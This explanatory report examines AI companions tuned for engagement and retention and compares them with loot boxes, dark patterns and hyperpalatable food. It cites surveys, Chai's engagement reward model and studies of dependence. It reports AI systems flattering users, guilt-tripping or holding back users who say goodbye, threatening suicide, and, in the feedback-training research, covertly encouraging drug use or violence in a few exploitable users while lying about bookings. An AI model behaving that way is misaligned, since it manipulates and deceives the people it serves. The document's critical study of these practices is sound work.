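# What loot box, dark pattern and food regulation can teach about AI companions trained for engagement

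## AI companions and the products they are compared with

An AI companion is a chatbot used or designed for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. It replies as a persistent character and stores details from conversations to use in later ones. Some companies train these chatbots, or choose between versions of them, so that people talk for longer and come back more often. Regulators have dealt with similar products before, including video games that sell random prizes, websites that make it hard to leave and food that people find hard to stop eating. The rules for those products, and their results, offer some guide to what rules for companions could do.

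### Who offers companions and who uses them

Dedicated apps are the easiest AI companions to recognise. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) traces the commercial apps from Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, through Replika in 2017 to Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021. Character.AI's users write the characters themselves, and by May 2026 it had more than twenty million monthly users and more than eighteen million characters.

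Most AI companionship, however, probably happens on general chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults say they use ChatGPT and 3% say they use Character.AI. A general chatbot becomes a companion when someone treats it as one, which makes the category hard to define in law. California's statute covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. New York's, as Rijo summarises it, covers systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both statutes exclude customer service bots and classify a system by what it does, regardless of what its maker calls it.

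How many people have an AI companion depends almost entirely on what one counts. The largest recent figure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which classes 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for it in May 2026, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). The Center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely (about 5% of adult internet users) and only 9% had used it for romantic chat (about 2%), but 31% called their chatbot a friend (about 8%).

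Those smaller numbers agree fairly well with a survey of 5,119 US adults that Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*. About half of those adults use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of the adults surveyed use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In Britain, a survey of 750 people reported in the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) found that nearly one in twenty rely on AI for emotional support. So between 2% and 10% of American adults have something like a companion relationship with AI, depending on the question, and the 27% figure should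 not be read as the share who do.

Figures for teenagers need the same care. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once and that over half used one a few times a month. It defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), and included ChatGPT. Robb, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that some teens may have confused companions with general chatbots. Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), asked what children did with AI without using the label "companion". It found that 37% of the children aged 9 to 17 who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, though only 5% of all the children surveyed would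 take such a problem to a chatbot first.

### How continued use earns money

Engagement is how much people use a service, measured for example by conversation length, messages sent or time spent. Retention is the share of users who are still using a service a given number of days after first using it. If 1,000 people first open an app on 1 March and 150 of them use it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 15%. A user can add to one measure without adding much to the other. Someone who chats for six hours one weekend and then deletes the app adds a lot to engagement but nothing to retention, while someone who says goodnight to a companion every evening adds little to time spent but still counts as a retained user.

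*Investing in Character.AI* (2023), by the venture capital firm a16z, put average use of the companion app at two hours a day per user. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, later gave a figure of 80 minutes, which The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. Both Character.AI figures come from people with an interest in reporting high use.

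Companies turn this use into revenue in several ways. Character.AI sells a subscription for $9.99 a month, but Rijo cites an industry estimate that fewer than 5% of users across the category pay for a subscription. Advertising is another source, and some of it now appears inside conversations. Demanuele and Arai's *AI companions* also describes companies keeping users engaged to gather data for further training. Makers of general chatbots value continued use too. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents advertising as a source of revenue and record daily and weekly user counts as a sign of growth.

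Character.AI's accounts suggest that an extra minute of use does not always make the company money, because every reply costs computing time. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that computing made up 45% of the company's costs. Monthly advertising revenue rose fivefold in thirteen months to $2.5 million, but that is about 12 cents a month for each of some twenty million users. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that AI companies "need to keep users on for as long as possible", which seems too simple given these figures.

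Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) recounts the lawsuits from families whose children had died or harmed themselves. But according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company conceded in its court filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. When it filed, the company kept the service running while it looked for a buyer, and said it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid.

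Wrtn, a Seoul company whose AI storytelling apps closely resemble companions, takes in more than $8 million a month from fewer than 500,000 users, or about $17 each, Osawa reported for The Information. The profitable users seem to be those who spend money and stay. Extra minutes from a free user are profitable only where the advertising or data is worth more than the replies cost. A rule against maximising time spent would therefore not cover a company that maximises subscription renewals.

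### How a chatbot is trained

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and, at each step, adjust the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. A model's training objective is the quantity that training tries to increase or decrease. In pretraining, this is the error in predicting text, which does not depend on whether anyone enjoys a conversation.

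Developers then steer the model toward replies that score well. They commonly show people two replies to the same message, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these judgements to build a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies to a conversation. They can then train the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, or leave it unchanged, have it generate several replies, and send the user only the highest-scoring one.

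What a chatbot learns depends on what its training score measures. Demanuele and Arai note that human feedback tends to reward agreement over accuracy, and the resulting chatbots flatter users. If a developer replaces the raters' opinions with a record of whether users wrote back, the same procedure trains the chatbot to get people to write back. The makers of Chai, a companion app, have published experiments of this kind. A chatbot trained this way can become clingy without anyone at the company instructing it to, or even knowing which habits of speech the training has strengthened.

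A developer can also end up with a model optimized for engagement without changing the training objective, through selection by A/B test. The company shows different model versions to random groups of users and keeps the one with the better measured result. If it measures retention and repeats the test often enough, it will end up with a model that retains people, even if its developers trained every version only to be helpful.

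### Loot boxes, dark patterns and hyperpalatable food

A loot box is a video game purchase whose contents depend on chance. The player pays to open a virtual crate or pack of cards and receives an item that may be common or extremely rare. Rewards that come at unpredictable intervals, known as variable rewards, tend to sustain repeated behaviour, as slot machines show. The publisher sets the odds, can change them in a software update, and has a record of every purchase. Players see only the items they receive, unless the publisher discloses the odds.

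A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A service might take one click to join and six screens to cancel, or show a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads. Designers can find such patterns by experiment, without a theory of persuasion. They can show two cancellation pages to random groups of customers, who never learn that there is another version, and keep whichever page loses fewer subscribers.

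Hyperpalatable food combines fat, sugar, salt or starch at levels that pass set thresholds linked to overeating. Ultra-processed food is a different category, defined by industrial manufacture and not by nutrients alone. A manufacturer can vary a recipe, test the versions on tasters and track sales. The packet lists ingredients and nutrients, but not the recipes the manufacturer rejected or what the chosen one did better.

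In each case the seller tunes the product against measured consumption, and the buyer cannot see the tuning. This is the core of the analogy with companions, and it is narrower than some other comparisons. Brookings likens companions to drugs and medical devices, and Demanuele and Arai liken them to social media. Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, warn of harm through "seduction", whereas others worry about AI escaping control. All three arguments concern effects on users, while the narrower analogy concerns how the product is made. Outsiders can seldom tell from the product alone whether a particular company uses this method. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. They may be right about the effect and still have no way of knowing the cause. For example,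 a chatbot may end every reply with a question because the raters whose judgments were used to train it found questions polite.

### Where the comparison strains

Three differences complicate borrowing from the older rules. The first is that a companion's output differs for every user. An inspector can buy a packet of crisps and be confident that the next packet is much the same, and a loot box draws its random rewards from a table of odds that could be printed. A companion's replies depend on the character, the stored memories and everything the user has typed, so no sample of conversations represents the rest as one packet represents a batch. The training objective, however, is usually common to very many users, which is one reason to want rules that cover it.

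Conversation is also speech, so a rule about what a chatbot may say when a user wants to leave restricts expression in a way that a rule on salt content does not. In the United States, such a rule is open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It is debatable whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech, and whether choosing a training objective is expression or merely a step in making a product.

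Some users benefit from companions. In the Center's survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after using AI, against 16% who feel worse. The Bennett School commentary mostly warns about companions, but it says they may reduce short-term anxiety and reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants governments to invest in public ones. Self-reports from people who chose to keep using a product are weak evidence, and loot boxes and snacks give pleasure too. But the warmth and memory for personal details that make a companion comforting also bring people back. A regulator can have sugar removed from a drink, but it is much less clear what could be removed from a companion's replies to reduce prolonged use without also reducing the comfort.

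### Legal tests, disclosure duties and audits

The rules for the older products fall into three kinds. One is the legal test, a question about a practice that a court or regulator must answer, with consequences that depend on the answer. Under gambling law, the test is roughly whether a player stakes something of value on chance for a prize worth money. Under European Union consumer law, it is whether a practice leads consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which lawyers call material distortion. A legal test can apply to a product nobody foresaw when the law was written. But someone has to prove the answer, and when the test concerns a seller's purpose or the effect of a hidden design, most of the evidence is in the seller's own records.

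Disclosure duties move some of that information to the buyer. Game publishers disclose odds, food companies list nutrients, and in some places operators of companions must now tell users that they are talking to software. The Bennett School commentary questions whether the companion notice does much, and quotes a user in a relationship with a companion who said, "I don’t doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Even users who take the notice seriously don't learn from it what the developer trained the companion to do.

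A design audit checks how a product was built and how it behaves against a stated standard. An auditor with access could read the data behind a reward model, or the measurements a company used to choose one version over another, neither of which users see. Setting the standard is the hard part, because a companion can have high retention whether it helps people or merely keeps them using it. An auditor would need some further measurement to tell the two apart.

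## Training a chatbot to prolong conversations

Chai Research, whose companions act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, built a reward model from users' behaviour instead of raters' opinions. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. If that is right, the company's logs already contain the judgements that other developers pay annotators to make. The models in the paper are tiny by today's standards, but the procedure is easy to follow, and larger companies have since published variants of it.

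### How user behaviour became labels

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. The company had trained it further on novels because it found that ordinary dialogue data made the chatbot bland. To build a reward model, Chai cut each logged conversation at every chatbot reply, so a conversation with twenty replies gave twenty training examples. The dataset held 50 million examples. Chai labelled each one 1 if the reply was engaging and 0 if it wasn't, based on what the user did next.

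One label recorded whether the conversation continued. A reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after it, and a 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply, which the user didn't answer, gets a 0. With K = 2, the last two replies do. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1 and that higher values gave no further improvement, but their paper has a placeholder "X" instead of a figure for the size of the improvement.

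The label is crude. The last reply gets a 0 whether the user stops out of boredom or because dinner is ready. Errors from such chance interruptions mostly average out over millions of conversations. But the label also marks the last reply as a failure when the user says a contented good night, and this error does not average out, because it occurs in every conversation that ends well.

Another label was 0 if the user pressed the button to ask for a different reply and 1 if not. Chai also tried star ratings, but 84% were the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

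The reward model itself was a version of GPT-2, in most tests the smallest one, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. It took in the end of the conversation together with a possible reply and produced an estimate of the probability that the label would be 1. In symbols,

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h),

where r is the reply, h the conversation before it and y the label. Training adjusted the reward model until its estimates fitted the recorded labels as closely as possible. More data helped more than a bigger model did: ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and a reward model ten times larger added about 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a small rival can't easily buy.

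Chai left the chatbot unchanged and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of four replies to each message. Generating sixteen replies lengthened conversations by almost 14% more, but it required more computing and risked slower answers, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. The pressure to prolong conversations came entirely from the selection step, so an inspector who examined only the chatbot, a model trained on novels, would have missed it.

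### Four replies to "I should go to bed"

Suppose a user writes "I should go to bed" at midnight, and the chatbot generates four possible replies. The replies and percentages here are invented.

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance that the user writes again |
|---|---|
| "Good night! Sleep well." | 15% |
| "You should. You have that interview tomorrow." | 30% |
| "Okay. What time is your alarm?" | 55% |
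| "Already? There's something I've been wanting to tell you." | 80% |

The app sends the fourth reply because it has the highest score. If the predictions are accurate, always choosing the highest-scoring reply would get the user to write again 80% of the time, compared with 45% if the app picked one of the four at random. The predictions are based only on how often earlier users answered similar messages. Replies that try to keep a departing user talking are common enough in companion apps that researchers have studied them. Irvine and colleagues also planned a "fly-wheel", in which the company would retrain both models on the newest conversations. Each time a user answered the fourth reply, the new data would then favor sending more replies like it.

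Real chat logs give some idea of what else the label might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and infatuated users probably both write more and draw more romantic replies. But a reward model learns from correlations, so it would score declarations of love highly whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

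### The thirty-day test

Chai then compared three reward targets with a version that had no reward model. The test ran for thirty days, with a separate group of new users for each version. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and another whether both would happen. Irvine and colleagues report these changes relative to the version without a reward model:

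| Reward target | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session, and the retry rate is the share of replies that users asked the chatbot to regenerate. All the changes are relative, so an app that keeps 15% of its users for thirty days would keep about 19.5% after a 30.3% gain. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so chance could explain the difference between 24.7% and 30.3%, but it is much less likely to explain the difference between 12.1% and 30.3%.

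The target that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention. In the thirty-day test, the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, although the paper's abstract presents a gain of up to 70% in conversation length as translating into that 30% gain. A rule against training for conversation length would have stopped Chai from using its first target but still allowed it to train on retries, which improved retention twice as much while hardly lengthening conversations.

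It is unclear whether such a rule should have covered retries. People who rarely ask for a different reply may be getting better replies, which is a good reason to come back. Irvine and colleagues measured only kinds of use, so their results can't show whether people came back for better replies or out of dependence.

### Chai's formula for engagement

A year later, Chai tested a chatbot that drew each reply at random from one of three small models, as described in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). All three already used the 2023 method of selecting replies with a reward model. On the twentieth day of the test, the mixture had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5.

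To define engagement, take a user u and a moment t. Let e(u, t) be 1 if the user interacts with the app between t − Δ and t + Δ, where Δ is a fixed stretch of time, and 0 otherwise. For a group of N users, engagement is

E(t) = (1/N) Σ e(u, t),

with the sum running over everyone in the group. Lu and colleagues then divide this by the same quantity for a control group. If 40 of 1,000 users are active around nine in the evening on day 20, against 32 of 1,000 in the control group, the ratio is 0.040 / 0.032 = 1.25. To summarise a whole month, they fit the curve E(t) = α·t^γ, in which α sets the initial level and γ how quickly use falls off. A chatbot can therefore beat another by starting higher or by fading more slowly.

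E(t) mixes time spent with retention, so Lu and colleagues' description of it as "the average time spent per visiting user" is not quite accurate. N includes everyone who joined the group, including people who have since left for good. E(t) therefore falls as people leave, even if those who remain talk as much as ever.

### Ratings from users

A developer can get a similar chatbot without rewarding continued use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main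 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it changed several things at once, including the handling of memory, its account does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of these users told the model, as they might tell a therapist, that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and gave it a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. The model had already had ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds of training on the ratings it was encouraging these users.

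Williams and colleagues then ran the training with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation, gave them that encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

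All of these ratings came from simulated users whose weaknesses were written in by the researchers, so the experiment can't show how many such users exist. It does suggest that very few of them are enough for training to produce a chatbot that exploits them, and that average scores across all users would probably not reveal the problem.

Getting users to agree with a chatbot may also be an efficient way to raise retention. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing with the chatbot, gaining an insight or returning within a number of days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention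 from the researchers' preferred mix of 26 signals. Choosing replies by predicted return produced about half the gain from that mix. A single reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back next week, so predicted return gives little basis for choosing between replies, but a reply can immediately affect whether the user agrees. The retention figures are themselves predictions by another model, and Zhu and colleagues trust them to rank the options but not to measure the differences between them.

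However, training on ratings doesn't always favour longer conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. But users tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the worst cases, it repeatedly said goodbye to people who had not tried to leave. In the bedtime example, this reward might well have favoured "Good night! Sleep well".

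### Selection and prompts

OpenAI's ratings might not have done lasting harm if the company had rejected the finished model. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI says its A/B tests cover ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so engagement can affect which version it keeps. Small gains add up, so a company that runs twenty tests and each time keeps a version with 2% more use will end up with almost 50% more use, if the gains last.

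A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour faster than by training if it edits the system prompt, the text it places ahead of every conversation to tell the chatbot how to behave. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o was an edit to this text late on a Sunday night. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also lists changes to system prompts among its longer-term remedies. A developer could use the same method to add flattery just as quickly. An instruction to end every reply with a question about the user's day would probably lengthen many conversations, and it would leave no trace in the model or its training data.

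Earlier messages in a conversation also act as a prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. Clingy behaviour could conceivably spread the same way, though the researchers did not test for it.

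### What developers say they optimize for

Nie and colleagues at Meta state that their goal is to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. Seven of the eight new models they released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased both measures in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

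Nie and colleagues based their main reward on trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. They also built a model much like Chai's, which predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used it to help choose replies for the training data. They decided against using such predictions as a direct reward because a chatbot learns to exploit them. For instance, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups comes to favour flattery. The precaution also protected engagement, since one model had scored unusually well with the reward model, but depth of use fell by 2.9% when real users got it. Meta screened the characters and their replies for safety, and Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, preachy tone, emojis and formatting, but their list of response measures does not include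 emotional dependence.

In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users per group, a new version of Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash, raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 percentage points and after seven days by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling, and agreed with the chatbot more. Zhu and colleagues argue that people have to come back before a mental health chatbot can help them, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with improvement in depression scores. They describe retention as one outcome, constrained by signals of users' welfare, rather than as the objective. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the weight given to each signal, which the researchers set by hand and users never see. The researchers did not measure symptoms in the test, and they acknowledge that the same method would work for a company that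 wanted only engagement.

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says that it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In the same statement, OpenAI says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

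A New York Times investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, found that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT for engagement and still relied on returning users as a key measure of success. Platformer reported that making the model less sycophantic reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it again without bringing back the old problems. Neither report contradicts the literal wording of OpenAI's denial, which concerns attention and time spent. A developer can raise retention without making conversations much longer. In Chai's test, retention rose by a quarter while conversations grew by less than 4%.

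## What companions do when users try to leave, and the evidence on dependence

Critics of AI companions often treat three claims as one: that companions prolong use, that prolonged use harms people, and that the training objective causes companions to prolong use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a companion could delay someone's departure without harming them, or for reasons unrelated to its training.

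### Replies to a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched conversations from three chatbots for sixty expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early general chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was over half. A company can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave, much as a website can when a customer clicks "cancel".

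The researchers tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders independently checked them for six kinds of manipulation, with almost perfect agreement. A manipulative reply could suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim that the departure hurt the companion, press for an answer, carry on as if the user had said nothing, or describe physically holding the user back. The paper's abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although no human user wrote them.

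PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The goodbyes came after only four exchanges, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such apps, so the rates for these three reflect their characters as well as the models behind them.

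Apps can also try to keep users through features outside the conversation. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, recorded scripted walk-throughs of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. They counted 276 dark patterns, although 89 of these belong to a catch-all category on which the annotators disagreed more often. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky also lets users spend that currency on random draws of cards of varying rarity, a feature very like a loot box. When the evaluators wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi answered "Wait, please don't go!", while Replika and Linky asked for a reason. These single messages show that such replies occur in ordinary use, but not how often.

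Neither test could show what happens months into a relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had been in a romantic relationship with a companion as young adults, and thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats. Companions ended message after message with a question and repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them. One woman's companion angrily blocked her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Another woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up.

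Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. It also covers general chatbots, and several participants were in relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The definition is hard to apply because a chatbot's question about tomorrow's exam, for example, may serve both the company and the user, and someone has to decide whose interest it mainly serves. The study also cannot show how common these patterns are, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their relationships.

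### How much longer people stay

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the manipulative replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then said goodbye when told to. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

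| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
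| Claims to be hurt by the departure | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", refers to messages sent after the hint and looks large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The hint kept people chatting 82 seconds longer. It worked again in a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, and just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. But participants did not choose when to leave, so the delay could be longer or shorter for someone who really has to go.

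Curiosity explained part of the extra time users stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after every manipulative reply. Those who stayed were mostly not enjoying themselves more. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user answered politely, as they would to a person.

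The hint held people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more inclined to quit the app. A company that uses desperate pleas may lose customers, but it has little commercial reason to give up the hint. Regulators who wait for complaints would probably hear more about the pleas than about the hint.

The evidence is therefore strong that certain replies delay a departure by a minute or so. These experiments did not measure whether people came back the next day, and in Chai's own tests the version with the longest conversations improved retention least. The best evidence on use over several weeks comes from a randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). People who used ChatGPT with an emotionally expressive voice spent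 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who used text. Design can change how long people use a chatbot, though in this trial the difference was under two minutes a day.

### Effects on loneliness and well-being

Companions can make lonely people feel better over minutes or days. Some of the best evidence comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, who also documented manipulative farewells. Their paper with Stefano Puntoni, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the work as five experiments with adults recruited online, in which people who had been lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using the chatbot.

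Results over four weeks are less clear. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

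Critics most often cite the finding that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it beyond five minutes. Someone whose friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more for that reason. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

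The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, even though a voice makes a chatbot seem more human. Because this comparison holds time constant, it leaves out any harm from the extra minutes people spent with the voices. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, but less dependent.

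An average can also hide the people most at risk. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over three million conversations alongside the same trial and found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals. Most participants in the trial used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day, and everyone in both experiments on farewells was an adult, so the results provide little evidence about teenagers who talk to a companion for hours.

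Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the companion's behaviour directly. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour: expressing feelings, claiming to have a life of its own and showing a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from cold to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

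At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, which version people used had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions had helped and the emotional ones had no effect, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to that comparison.

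Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern researchers associate with dependence. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations and liking by ratings of the chatbot, and 23% of participants fitted the pattern. The relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotions. This is the best evidence so far that companion-like behaviour can create attachment without improving well-being. But the pattern comes from trends in questionnaire answers, and people can fit it without losing sleep or neglecting friends. All the versions also had the same number of scheduled sessions, so the study compared styles of conversation and did not test the effect of longer use.

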